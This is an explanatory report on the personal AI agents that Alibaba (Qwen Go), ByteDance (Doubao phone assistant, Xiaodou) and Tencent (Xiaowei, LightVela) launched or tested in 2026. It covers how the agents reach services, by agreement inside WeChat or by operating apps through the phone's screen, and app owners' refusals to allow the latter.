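# Personal AI assistant agents from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

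## What a personal agent is and how the three companies came to launch one

A personal agent is an AI system that takes a goal from one user and carries out the steps itself, using that user's accounts, data and preferences. A user might ask it to recover money for a late flight, book a badminton court or find the cheapest fridge after subsidies and delivery fees. The agent then searches, fills in forms and sometimes makes phone calls. In autumn 2026, China's three largest consumer internet companies were all releasing or testing such products. Alibaba has Qwen Go, inside its Qwen app. ByteDance has Xiaodou, which grew out of a project codenamed Spell. Tencent has Xiaowei, an assistant inside the messaging app WeChat, and LightVela, a service that keeps an agent running in the cloud that the user can message. Much of this is still being tested and is open only to selected users or people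 with an invitation.

A personal agent runs on a large language model, as a chatbot does. A chatbot only shows the user the model's text, whereas an agent's software turns that text into clicks, messages and orders. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, a report for the Associated Press, Ortutay (2026) explains that a chatbot helps to word an email reply, while an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out an answer and send it.

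Voice assistants could set alarms and play songs long before that, but an engineer had to write a routine for each command beforehand, and a request that matched no routine failed. A language model lets an agent attempt a task for which nobody has written the steps. In practice the distinction is a matter of degree, and Alibaba's Qwen app has been on both sides of it. Early in 2026 the app could already order goods, taxis and deliveries. *首发｜升级个人AI助理，千问将推出Personal Agent「千问Go！」*, an article by 申 on the finance site Wallstreetcn, describes those jobs as short ones with a clear target, such as getting a car home or a beef rice bowl at noon. Alibaba intends Qwen Go for errands that need repeated checking, bargaining and comparison, where each result changes what to do next.

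An office agent may run on much the same software as a personal agent, but it works with an employer's documents and toward the employer's goals. All three companies sell one. ByteDance launched Doubao Work on 25 August to draft documents, tidy meeting notes and process data across programs, according to *ByteDance’s Doubao reportedly preparing personal AI agent* (Wu, 2026). It competes with Alibaba's Qwen Office and Tencent's WorkBuddy, according to *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (北京商报 [Beijing Business Today], 2026). Qwen Office gives its agents a company's internal knowledge, group chats and business records. A personal agent needs to know about one person's orders, health, budget and family, and that information is spread across many places that no employer controls.

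### The loop behind an errand

An agent completes an errand by repeatedly reading the situation, choosing a step, taking it and checking the result. A small refund from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, illustrates all four actions. Taobao pays back the difference on some goods if the price drops within a set period after purchase, but the buyer has to notice the drop and find the right form. A Qwen Go tester knew little more than that such refunds existed.

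According to 申, the agent opened Taobao, found the page for price claims and went through the user's orders. The National Business Daily reports the Qwen team's description of the procedure in *“千问Go！”即将发布，AI已能协商航班理赔、预约场馆* (2026). For each order, the agent compares the purchase date with the protection period, and the price paid with the current price. It then submits the claim and confirms how much money will arrive and when. In this case, one item qualified, a non-stick titanium wok, and the tester got back 52 yuan.

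A recorded sequence of clicks has no check at the end of each round, so it would carry on even if Taobao rejected the claim. An agent's model receives the rejection as new input and picks another step, perhaps another order or a message to customer service. 申 argues that completion rates depend on this ability to change route. If a phone call does not go through, the agent returns to the app, and if the chat with customer service drops, it looks for another way to continue. The wok story came from a user who chose to share a success, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it works.

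### What each company brings

A personal agent also needs services it can act on. 每日经济新闻 lists getting permission to operate on outside platforms and connecting enough services among the main obstacles to bringing personal agents into daily life. The three companies start from quite different positions in this respect.

Alibaba owns or is closely tied to many of the services people might need for an errand. 人人都是产品经理's *腾讯悄悄做了个“中国版Muse”* (2026), an essay on a Chinese site for product managers, lists Taobao for shopping, Alipay for payments, Amap for maps and rides, and Fliggy for travel. Alibaba also has an audience for these services. *Personal Agent，千问拿到新赛点* (山上, 2026), an article on the technology site DoNews, reported that the Qwen app has gained more than 300 million users since it opened in November 2025, and that over 1,000 outside firms have applied to connect their services to it.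 The user figure is a running total since launch, a much weaker measure than daily use.

ByteDance owns the chatbot Doubao and Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. These give it an enormous audience and a shopping business inside Douyin, but many errands require apps that other companies own. ByteDance first addressed this with the Doubao phone assistant, which operates those apps through the phone's screen.

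Tencent has WeChat, which holds a user's contacts, group chats and payments, along with mini programs, the small apps that shops and public services run inside it. A Tencent agent can therefore find the user, the merchant and the means of payment in one place. The essay on 人人都是产品经理 ends with a guess that Tencent's personal agent will eventually run in WeChat. Tencent had already begun a limited test of Xiaowei there in June.

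### Muse and the other foreign rivals

Chinese coverage of these products often mentions Muse, an app from the American company Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta released Muse to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, as they would to a person. It can send an email or book a trip. It can also work on open-ended tasks, such as selling a car for a better price, and continue after the user has closed the app.

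Muse can do this because each user's copy has its own computer. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a virtual machine, a walled-off share of a server in a data centre, with a browser and storage for the user's data and logins. A second program, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel allows it. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. It must ask the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and it keeps a full log of what it has done and plans to do. For purchases, a Stripe payment service issues a single-use card number. Most functions are free, and heavier users can subscribe. All this is Meta's own account.

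By 22 September Muse had passed ChatGPT to lead Apple's ranking of free apps, according to *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* (Revell, 2026). On 27 September 人人都是产品经理 gave Chinese readers an estimate from the analytics firm Sensor Tower of more than 3.4 million downloads in under three weeks. Hutchinson (2026) updated the figures a few days later in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, and by 21 October American downloads had reached an estimated 10.2 million.

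Some of that is due to advertising. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that Meta spent 23% of its advertising money on Muse in September and 39% in the first weeks of October. Seven-day retention, the share of new users who come back after a week, was 30% in the United States. The download counts are therefore good evidence of curiosity and of Meta's reach, but weaker evidence that people have permanently handed their errands to Muse.

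Similar agents came before Muse, even in America. SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot on 11 August, at prices from 30 dollars a month. It also gives each bot a persistent cloud computer, and a user can run several bots at once, with a "chief of staff" bot assigning the work. 董 reports in *个人Agent入口大战升级！Grok Bot周活激增、Muse登顶App Store，OpenAI最快本周迎战* that Grok Bot had 418,000 weekly users in mid-September. The same article describes Instinct, an invitation-only start-up whose agent makes restaurant bookings and shops for about 100,000 users by text message and telephone. 每日经济新闻 reported that Instinct had raised a billion dollars by mid-October, at a valuation of ten billion.

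The press has used two names for OpenAI's agent. On 28 September, the newswire Cailian (财联社) called the coming product "o" in *OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse* (2026), after a brand mark found in documents for the ChatGPT Pro subscription. OpenAI launched it the next day as "dots", the name used in its announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), and in Fried's *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026). Both names evidently refer to the same product, and "dots" is the correct one. Some later articles, including Wu's of 30 September, still called it "o". Each dot has its own cloud computer, works around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps.

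### The order of events

The dates for the Chinese products come from three news reports. 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手之后，字节被曝将推出个人助理产品* (2026), from the technology desk of the portal Phoenix, covers the phone assistant and Spell. 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节、腾讯加速个人AI智能体研发，追赶Meta Muse* (2026) relays the magazine Caixin's date for LightVela. IT之家's *阿里AI智能体“千问Go！”上线“我的应用”功能* (2026), from the site IT Home, is the source for the October news of Qwen Go's new functions.

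| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | ByteDance | Technical preview of the Doubao phone assistant, on a prototype Nubia handset |
| Early 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen app takes orders for shopping, taxis and deliveries |
| April 2026 | ByteDance | Internal tests of Spell begin |
| June 2026 | Tencent | Limited test of Xiaowei begins in WeChat |
| 8 September 2026 | Meta | Muse launches in the United States |
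| September 2026 | ByteDance | Consumer version of the phone assistant arrives on the Nubia NaviX Ultra |
| 22 September 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen team announces a faster push for a personal agent at the Apsara Conference |
| Late September 2026 | Tencent | LightVela goes online for developers, by Caixin's dating |
| 29 September 2026 | ByteDance | First press reports of Spell |
| 13 October 2026 | Alibaba | News of Qwen Go, with testers' accounts |
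| 25 October 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen Go adds "My Apps", which builds small apps from a spoken or typed request |
| 24 November 2026 | ByteDance | Invitation-only public test of Xiaodou begins |

Reports on 13 October described Qwen Go as about to launch and quoted people who had test access. On 25 October, users still had to queue for an invitation to both My Apps and the Pro version, which operates phones and computers in the cloud.

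### How far Muse prompted the rush

These dates suggest only that Muse hurried at least one of the Chinese companies, ByteDance, into finishing a kind of product that all three were already developing.

There is fairly direct evidence that ByteDance hurried. People with knowledge of the project told the news service Sina Tech that the attention on Muse and Instinct had led the Doubao team to speed up its public release. Someone inside the company separately told Caixin that work had intensified before the National Day holiday, which starts on 1 October. According to a report in the outlet 大厂日爆, relayed by 凤凰网科技, the Doubao product teams were told over the Mid-Autumn holiday in late September to rebuild a product quickly to match Muse and have a trial version ready for internal testing by 30 September. That account comes from a single outlet, and the articles do not show whether the teams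 met the deadline. The public test of Xiaodou began eight weeks after the deadline.

The main evidence against calling the project a copy comes from the same reports, which say Spell was under way by April, five months before Muse appeared. Caixin says the project started that month, while Sina Tech's sources say internal tests had already begun, which would mean the work started earlier. Wu says ByteDance had held Spell back partly because of the phone assistant's release schedule, and adds that the idea of a personal agent was then at an early stage. Muse seems to have removed the reason for waiting by showing that ordinary consumers would install a personal agent. The new ByteDance project brought in the Doubao chatbot team alongside the phone assistant team that had led Spell.

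There is little evidence about Alibaba beyond the timing. Two weeks after Muse's launch, the Qwen team announced at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou, that it would "加速打造 Personal Agent", roughly "speed up the building of a Personal Agent". 山上 and 人人都是产品经理 both print that phrase without quotation marks, so it is a reporter's paraphrase rather than a transcript, though the wording is probably the company's own, taken from a slide or a press text.

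The rest of 山上's account makes clearer what the team meant by it. The team wants to build what it calls personal context, a lasting record of who the user is, of particular areas such as health, study and money, and of what happens across the user's devices. It would then connect that record to specialised agents. Zheng Sishou, who heads the Qwen product, said on the record that Qwen's own abilities "are not enough" to serve the whole of a person's life, and that other industries have to contribute theirs. Alibaba's press release for the same day (2026) leads with chips, models and cloud computing, and quotes the chief executive, Eddie Wu, as saying that the truly groundbreaking products of the era "have not yet arrived".

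"Speed up" implies that work had already begun, and the taxi and shopping orders from early 2026 support this. Alibaba was also building on the Qwen app, which was nearly a year old. It was very likely paying attention to Muse, since it announced faster work two weeks after Muse became a hit and had testers showing off refunds three weeks later. Nobody at Alibaba has said publicly that Muse changed the schedule.

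The case for imitation is weakest for Tencent. 人人都是产品经理 calls LightVela a "Chinese Muse" but says it came out before Muse, without giving a date. Caixin dates the launch to late September, which would put it after Muse. Tencent's cloud team did not write the agent but hosts Hermes, an open-source agent from the American group Nous Research, and connects it to WeChat and other messaging apps. A team could package existing software like this in a few weeks, so even a firm launch date would give little evidence of whether Tencent was copying Muse. Xiaowei is better evidence that it was not following Meta, because Tencent was already testing Xiaowei with WeChat users in June, nearly three months before Meta released anything.

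## Reaching services by agreement: Tencent's assistants in WeChat

An agent that orders a drink needs access to the shop's ordering system, and the simplest way to get it is with the shop's permission. Tencent set out its terms for such access in WeChat in a guide for mini program developers, published on 8 June 2026, twelve days before it widened the test of Xiaowei.

### How an owner opts in

Before WeChat's AI can use a mini program, the developer must authorise it in the AI section of the mini program's management page, as 黄昱 (2026) explains in *微信AI在路上，开发者接入的指引上线了*. *Create a Text Generation AI Skill*, a tutorial from Tencent's developer platform CloudBase, shows the same setting under "AI Capabilities". The developer can then turn on automatic mode, development mode or both.

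Automatic mode needs no extra programming. When the developer submits the mini program for review, the platform also reads its source code and analyses its pages so the assistant can operate them directly. The assistant still uses pages designed for people, but it can draw on this earlier analysis of how they work.

In development mode, the developer writes functions specifically for the assistant, and WeChat tests and reviews them before the assistant may call them. Tencent Cloud's *用微信云开发，将你的小程序快速接入微信 AI 生态* (2026), a guide for programmers, uses a to-do list as an example. The developer packages the functions as a "skill", along with the cards that display results in the chat and a file that describes, for the model, what each function does and where its inputs must come from. To add an item, the model must take the text from the user's own words, and it must ask if the user has not said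 what to add. To tick an item off, it must use an identifier that an earlier call returned.

A model can fail to follow such instructions, and the guide warns developers not to trust AI-generated inputs. In its sample code, the server therefore checks that the item belongs to the user before making the change the model proposed.

If the owner leaves both modes off, WeChat's AI cannot recommend or call the mini program. The mini program otherwise works as before.

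Several large companies joined early. 钛媒体's *微信Agent“小微”亮相* names the delivery company Meituan, the retailer JD.com, the travel agency Ctrip, the shopping app Dewu and the ride-hailing company Didi. The appliance maker TCL had connected and tested its mini programs for televisions and air conditioners, according to the trade site CHEAA. But two days after the guide came out, Cheng (2026) noted in *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* that the programme was still in internal testing. Tencent Cloud told developers at the time that they could not yet submit skills for review. The first users of Xiaowei therefore probably saw mostly automatic mode in June.

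### A milk tea with less ice

*微信AI助手“小微”开启内测* (2026), a summary of early users' posts by the games site 3DM, describes a typical request for a Heytea milk tea with less ice and 30% sugar. Xiaowei opens either Heytea's mini program or Meituan's delivery mini program and handles the order up to payment, which the user confirms by hand. Hotel bookings and taxis work the same way.

WeChat's developer documentation traces a nearly identical order in development mode, for a latte with less sugar:

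1. The user's message goes to Tencent's servers. The model there loads the shop's skill and picks the function that creates an order.
2. WeChat on the user's phone downloads the skill's code and runs it, separately from the mini program itself. The code identifies the customer through the WeChat login and asks the shop's server to create the order.
3. The shop sends back the order details. The model reads them and has the phone display the order on a card in the chat.
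4. The user taps "confirm payment" on the card. The model receives the tap as a new message and calls the shop's payment function.
5. The shop prepares the charge and WeChat's payment screen opens. The code then checks with the shop whether the payment went through, and the model has the phone show the result.

Since 3 July, according to WeChat's changelog, functions that the model calls can no longer open the payment screen. Developers must instead put the payment step on the card or send the user to a page in the mini program. The same update removed 19 other abilities from these functions, including choosing an address, scanning a code and making a phone call. Most of these abilities either present the user with a choice or have an effect outside the chat. The model can still prepare the order, but the user now completes it on a card or page from the shop.

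Development mode should make such an order more reliable. Tencent Cloud's template for a drinks shop has separate steps for finding a drink, choosing its options, entering an address and paying. The assistant can then send "less ice" to the shop as a labelled option instead of having to find the right button. The shop also returns a record that the model can compare with the request, and a redesigned menu page should not break anything.

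Testers in June found that Xiaowei did less than this. 卫夕指北, in *微信6年来最大改版*, found that it still operated many mini programs by reading the screen. For cinema tickets, the user had to open the mini program to complete the last step. In 黄青春 (2026), *这次，微信赌上了一切*, Xiaowei did more for a takeaway order, finding the shop and filling in the order so that the user only had to pay. 连冉 (2026), in *实测「微信小微」*, thought Xiaowei mostly helped people find and reach a service and did not complete the transaction for them. The accounts would differ in roughly this way if only some developers had prepared their mini programs for the assistant.

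The design also limits how long a task can last. WeChat shuts down the environment that runs the skill 30 minutes after the assistant goes into the background, or sooner if the phone runs low on memory. That is enough time to order a coffee, but not to follow a refund claim over a week.

### WeLM and the reasons for a custom model

Xiaowei runs mainly on WeLM, a language model that WeChat's own AI team first released in October 2022. It passes some requests to DeepSeek, a Chinese model from outside Tencent. Tencent's customer service told 每日经济新闻 only that Xiaowei uses several models, both in-house and open-source. According to 连冉, Tencent chose the fourth version of WeLM for Xiaowei rather than Hunyuan, its flagship model family.

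Tencent briefly gave its reasons on 12 August, describing WeLM as a customised model focused on user privacy, WeChat's own uses and efficient computing, according to 观点新媒体's *腾讯启动微信AI智能体小微灰度测试 由定制模型WeLM驱动* (2026).

Efficiency matters because WeChat has about 1.43 billion monthly users, and even a tiny cost per question would add up quickly. WeLM is a mixture-of-experts model, which reduces computation by using only some of its parameters to produce each piece of text. Speed was another aim, since someone asking what a group chat has decided will not wait as long as a programmer waits for code. 连冉 found that Xiaowei replied almost instantly, and attributes this partly to a technique called Hidden Decoding, which keeps the model's intermediate reasoning internal instead of writing it out for the user.

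The model also has to handle long conversations. WeLM can take in 128,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads or writes) at once. This is roughly 90,000 to 100,000 Chinese characters, enough for a long group chat. 卫夕指北 adds that owning the model makes it easier for Tencent to train it further on tasks specific to WeChat.

3DM and 黄青春 both describe WeLM as good at logic and mathematics, but 钛媒体 says it is clearly behind DeepSeek at both, and that Xiaowei therefore uses DeepSeek for harder questions. None of them gives test scores. 钛媒体's account is easier to believe because it explains why Tencent would use a second model.

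### What Xiaowei can do, and who has it

Users open Xiaowei from a small robot icon with green eyes at the top left of WeChat's main screen. It takes speech by default, though users can also type, and it reads its answers aloud. According to the customer service reply that IT之家 published, it can change settings, send messages, make calls, order takeaway and generate pictures. It also summarises documents, sets reminders and makes playlists. It asks before sending a message, and the user has to enter a password to transfer money.

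Xiaowei's more distinctive functions use data already in WeChat. A user can ask what friends have posted on Moments, WeChat's social feed, or about their own payment and exercise records. Xiaowei does not read private or group chats unprompted, but a user can call it up inside a chat to summarise the discussion or draft a reply. It can also answer questions about an open article or video.

Xiaowei can also build small tools. 连冉 asked for a place to keep scraps of notes and almost immediately got a working mini program with sections for work, ideas and daily life. Only the person who made such a tool can use it, and it cannot take payments. Xiaowei was much more limited with WeChat's favourites, where it could save a new note but could not organise the existing collection.

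Early users disagreed about how significant the update was. 黄青春 describes one group that saw a built-in chatbot with a few conveniences, and another that had tried the mini programs and home-made tools and thought the update was the most disruptive in WeChat's history.

All of Xiaowei's conversations are in a single window, like a chat with a friend. 卫夕指北 thinks this is meant to make Xiaowei easy for people who have never used an AI app, but expects it to cause trouble with longer jobs. Someone who asked Xiaowei to follow five errands at once would have to search for each one in the same message history.

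Access to the test has grown slowly. Users on several platforms reported getting Xiaowei on 20 June, when Tencent widened the test. That month, 3DM relayed a report that Tencent was aiming for a larger public release in the third quarter, but on 12 August Tencent still called the test small-scale and gave neither a number of testers nor a launch date. According to 机型向导录's *微信原生AI助手小微灰测怎么获得内测资格？* (2026), users could not apply and had to wait for Tencent to select them. A week later, 数码拆解局's *微信AI助手小微灰度测试新增16个AI入口，你被选中了吗？* (2026) counted 16 places in WeChat where AI functions appeared, but only for randomly selected users. Both sources are small accounts on the portal Sina, but their descriptions fit Tencent's announcement.

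### A link for phone makers' assistants

WeChat has also opened a narrower route for other companies' assistants. 每日经济新闻 reported in a 4 June headline that WeChat had launched "A2A" (agent-to-agent) interoperability, in which one company's assistant sends a request to another company's software. Under Tencent's arrangement with phone makers, a user can tell the phone's built-in assistant to send a WeChat message or start a video call, and the assistant passes the request to WeChat.

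Tencent decides which requests to accept, and WeChat carries them out. The phone's assistant therefore does not have to open WeChat, find the contact and press the buttons itself, but it also gets no general control of the app.

Tencent has a commercial reason to keep this link narrow. 卫夕指北 argues that Xiaowei's main rivals are assistants built into the phone, such as Apple's Siri, Google's Gemini and the phone makers' own, rather than chatbot apps like Doubao. According to 虎嗅 (2026), Tencent's management holds that operating systems should stay neutral and must not take over an app's functions without permission. The link lets a phone maker offer two popular commands while leaving the rest of WeChat to Xiaowei.

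### LightVela, an agent that stays on

LightVela's agent, Hermes from Nous Research, keeps working when the user's computer is off. Hermes is free to install, but anyone who wants to run it themselves has to set up a server, get access to a model and keep the program running. 人人都是产品经理 describes a much shorter process on LightVela, in which the user picks a model, gives the agent a personality, adds skills and connects it to WeChat.

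The agent keeps its memory when the user switches models, for example from DeepSeek to Kimi, or moves between messaging apps. Someone can discuss a project in WeChat in the morning and continue in ByteDance's work app Feishu in the afternoon. LightVela also connects to Tencent's QQ and WeCom and to Alibaba's DingTalk. Users can schedule tasks, such as a news summary every morning or a progress report every Friday, and the agent can send the first message when a reminder is due.

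LightVela's access to WeChat differs from Xiaowei's. Users chat with its agent in WeChat and can send it text, pictures, files and voice messages. 卫夕指北 calls earlier links of this sort weak. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao, for example, was available as a WeChat contact, but it could summarise a conversation only after the user forwarded it. LightVela seems to have the same limitation. It can remind a user at nine to send a contract, but none of the functions that 人人都是产品经理 describes would let it order through Heytea's mini program. Hermes does have a browser, so it can try a shop's website.

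The conflicting launch dates for LightVela, before Muse and in late September, could both be right if Tencent opened the service quietly and presented it to developers later. A new version was out by 17 November, when NetEase (2026) carried a hands-on test, *腾讯版Muse？LightVela新版实测*. The headline describes the new version as simpler than Hermes but still not perfect.

Nous Research has begun to offer something similar itself. In early November it started testing a Hermes phone app, and the places filled almost immediately, according to 智东西's *Hermes Agent手机端要来了！能读取手机数据，内测名额秒没* (2026). The app can connect to a user's own machine or to an agent that Nous hosts in its cloud. Tencent does not own the agent, so its advantage is mostly convenience and the connection to Chinese messaging apps.

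### The closure of QClaw

Tencent is shutting down QClaw, an older agent from the team behind PC Manager, its utility program for Windows. QClaw ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and testing began in March 2026. Users could tell it from WeChat to organise files or carry out longer jobs remotely, without needing to know how to program.

On 24 September the QClaw team stopped new registrations and subscription sales and announced that the service would end on 24 December 2026. Existing users can continue until then. Those with time left on a subscription can ask for a refund, according to 第一财经's *腾讯版小龙虾QClaw将停止运营* (2026). Tencent also provides a tool for moving data to WorkBuddy, its office agent, and gives 1,000 credits to users who complete the move.

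Tencent says it closed QClaw because of a business adjustment. A company representative told 郑 (2026), in *腾讯回应QClaw停止运营*, that it wanted to combine resources and provide a better agent service. An earlier reorganisation makes this general explanation more specific. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯QClaw宣布12月24日停运，即日起停止新用户注册* (2026) cites reports that in July Tencent moved QClaw's business and part of its team into the department responsible for WorkBuddy. That department then had two overlapping agents and kept the one for office work. Tencent has not said whether QClaw had too few users or cost too much.

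QClaw's users depend on Tencent's decisions much as mini program owners do. Those who want to stay with Tencent have three months to move to a product with a somewhat different purpose.

### Who decides what the assistant can reach

Access by agreement has two advantages. The service's owner has given permission, so it has no reason to block the assistant for unauthorized access. And in development mode, the assistant gets functions written and tested for the purpose. Automatic mode also has the owner's permission but is probably less reliable, since the assistant still has to navigate ordinary pages.

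The main drawback is Tencent's control over the process. Tencent reviews the functions, and its model chooses which service to call. For the milk tea order, Xiaowei can use Heytea's own mini program or Meituan's. The customer gets the same drink either way, but the choice determines which company handles the order and gets the customer's attention. People made that choice when they looked for a shop themselves, but now Tencent's software can make it for them unless they specify which one to use.

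黄青春 expects traffic now spread across WeChat's pages to gather at this entrance. Mini programs would become components that the assistant calls, and much of the design work on their pages would lose its value. The article also raises the question of how Tencent will separate its own services from those of outside companies. The question is already practical because, according to 虎嗅, Xiaowei can show product links from WeChat's own shopping service.

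卫夕指北 is more optimistic, at least about small developers. People rarely come across their services now, and an assistant that matches requests to services could bring them customers without advertising. Some businesses also have little to lose if nobody sees their pages. When someone tops up a phone, for example, both buyer and seller just want the transaction completed. The essay suggests that WeChat still makes users complete many tasks inside mini programs partly to protect the interests of the programs' owners. If WeChat is too cautious, users may prefer to finish the job in one step with Alipay or Doubao.

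Both arguments depend on how many people end up using Xiaowei. While the test is small, a shop can leave both modes off and lose almost nothing. If hundreds of millions of people start ordering lunch through Xiaowei, a shop that stays out will miss those orders, so the choice will be voluntary only formally.

Large companies can more easily refuse to open their mini programs to WeChat's AI. None of the early partners in these reports belongs to Alibaba or ByteDance, which are building competing assistants. If a company refuses, Xiaowei cannot call its mini program, even for a customer who has an account there and wants the assistant to use it.

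## Operating apps through the phone's screen: the Doubao phone assistant and Qwen Intelligence

An agent can also use an app as a customer does, by reading the screen and tapping buttons. This method needs no functions written for agents, so in principle it works in any app on the phone, even if the app's owner hasn't agreed to it. ByteDance built the Doubao phone assistant around this method, but by the evening of 14 October 2026, the owners of 155 apps had refused to let the assistant operate them.

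### From screenshot to tap

Google has built screen operation into Android for assistants that phone makers install in advance, and Android Developers' *Android Computer Control* explains how it works. One of Google's examples is a request for a small tea to collect from the user's favourite cafe. An assistant would handle it roughly like this:

1. The assistant opens the cafe's app and captures the screen as an image.
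2. The model picks out the controls in the image, such as the search box, the list of drinks and the basket button, and works out where each one is.
3. The model chooses an action, for example a tap on "small", and the assistant sends the app a simulated touch at that position. It can also swipe or type.
4. The assistant captures the screen again. If the basket now holds a small tea, the model moves on to the pick-up time. If not, it tries something else.

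The cycle repeats until the order is ready, and the assistant can then hand control to the user to pay. In Google's version, one session can use up to six apps, one after another, on a virtual display in the background. The cafe app's developer does not have to change anything.

Android normally keeps apps apart, so an assistant needs special permissions to operate other apps. Google's framework requires a privileged permission, and Android also asks the user before the assistant operates an app for the first time. The Doubao phone assistant relied on more general permissions. One of them, INJECT_EVENTS, lets software simulate finger taps. Phone makers typically reserve it for their own system components, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. Another lets the assistant record the screen, according to a developer's blog post, *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*.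 An app company cannot give itself permissions like these, so ByteDance partnered with ZTE, the phone maker that owns the Nubia brand.

### Where it goes wrong

Most failures happen because the agent is using pages designed for people. A pop-up advertisement may appear after the agent takes a screenshot but before it taps, so it taps the advertisement instead. A menu redesign can move or rename the button it needs. Login checks are a harder problem, because app owners add puzzles, passwords and face scans partly to keep software out. The agent usually has to stop and ask the user to complete them.

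Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and the agent could never correct a mistake, a 100-step task would succeed about 37% of the time. Agents do better because they check the screen after each step and can go back to correct mistakes.

They have also improved quickly. DoNews' *全球第一！荣耀GUI智能体登顶权威榜单MobileWorld* reports that an agent from the phone maker Honor took first place on MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, on 29 June with a success rate of 66.5%. Less than two months later, Alibaba released Qwen-UI-Agent, a model for operating screens, and reported a score of 82.1%. That still means it failed nearly one task in five, a high rate for everyday tasks such as ordering dinner. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen-UI-Agent，移动端基准超越GPT 5.6与Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) also reports a score of 92.2% on Alibaba's own benchmark of over 400 tasks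 on real phones.

Developers also reduce the number of taps an agent needs. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's model team, describes an agent that mixes screen operation with typed commands and direct calls to software tools. A single command can set an alarm that would otherwise take half a dozen taps, and pop-ups can't interrupt it. Qwen-UI-Agent works similarly on computers, where nearly half of its actions are commands.

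### A prototype and its first week

ByteDance and ZTE put the Nubia M153 on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan, about 495 dollars. It was a prototype for developers and early adopters. In *ByteDance tests AI phone OS ambitions with Doubao assistant on ZTE prototype*, Xiao describes it as a testing platform rather than a ByteDance phone. But ByteDance had considerable influence on the software. New owners signed in with a Doubao account instead of the phone maker's, and Qi Yingnan, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told a Chinese newspaper that ZTE had in effect customised an operating system for Doubao.

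Given a spoken request, the assistant could compare a product's price across several shopping apps and place the order, book a flight, or reply to WeChat messages. Within two days, WeChat was logging out some of the assistant's users. Taobao and Alipay showed warnings, and some banking apps blocked access.

ByteDance attributed the WeChat logouts to security controls, according to a summary on the technology site DoNews. The company said that users had granted the permissions, that simulated taps began only when a user started them and could be interrupted at any time, and that the assistant did not store what was on the screen. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and that the assistant might have triggered its existing security measures.

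The two statements are consistent. WeChat presumably checks for simulated taps because spammers and fraudsters use them too, and an automatic check for them would log an agent's user out without anyone at Tencent deciding to do so. This explains the first days better than the later period, when Tencent openly refused access.

On 5 December, four days after the launch, ByteDance restricted the assistant's use in financial apps, in some games and for farming points and rewards, where software repeats small actions that an app rewards people for doing. ByteDance said it wanted to work out rules with app makers and defended users' right to reasonable use of AI. Another dispute arose in February 2026 over an alleged security flaw. ByteDance called the reports malicious exaggeration and said nobody had properly reported the flaw to the company. It also said it had strengthened the assistant's protection.

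In the meantime, buyers used the prototype for months to order taxis and takeaway. The magazine China Entrepreneur, in an article on 凤凰网科技, reports that initial sales were in the tens of thousands and that 90% of the most-used apps gradually came to support the assistant's screen operation. It gives no source for the 90% figure, and "support" may only mean that the app's owner had not yet blocked the assistant.

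### The consumer version and the right to refuse

ByteDance released the consumer version on 14 September 2026, and the first phone to carry it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later from 5,999 yuan. The software emphasises stability and everyday use, and can answer questions about whatever is on the screen, search the phone's files and turn recordings into notes. Phone operation, which made the prototype famous, is still in beta.

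It came with a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). An app's owner can allow the assistant, forbid it entirely, or forbid only certain actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. The owner can do so through the protocol or by answering ByteDance's email, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). Owners can also set finer limits. For example, a shop could let the assistant browse but not delete an order.

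Before the assistant acts, a separate policy module decides whether to allow the action based on which agent made the request, the phone's basic security rules, the app owner's declaration and the user's permission. The phone's system enforces the decision at the points where software captures the screen or enters a tap, so the limit does not depend on the model behaving correctly. The system also records each request, the rule that applied and the result.

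For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose owners had explicitly agreed. On launch day, a 每日经济新闻 reporter couldn't use it to post on the social app Xiaohongshu, order from Meituan or shop on Taobao, but it worked with ByteDance's own products, according to the account relayed by 凤凰网科技. The rule also applied to the M153, whose owners lost the phone-operation feature on 14 September. Several complained that they had got out of the habit of ordering taxis and meals by hand.

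After 14 October, ByteDance treats an app owner's failure to reply as permission for Doubao to operate the app. It is opening these apps gradually, according to how risky it considers each one, and owners can still refuse at any time. Xiaowei, by contrast, stays out of a mini program whose owner does nothing.

Many owners did reply. 李 (2026), in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, counted 151 refusals on the morning of 14 October, and by the evening there were 155. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) gives the breakdown from ByteDance's list:

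| Owner, with related companies | Apps | Examples or main business |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 | WeChat, QQ, the chatbot Yuanbao, the game Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Amap, the Qwen app |
| Kuaishou | 14 | Short video |
| Meituan | 11 | Food delivery and local services |
| Ezviz | 7 | Home cameras |
| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, several banks, the three mobile carriers |

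The total is really a minimum. The Beijing News noticed that ByteDance had marked the Tencent and Alibaba entries "including but not limited to".

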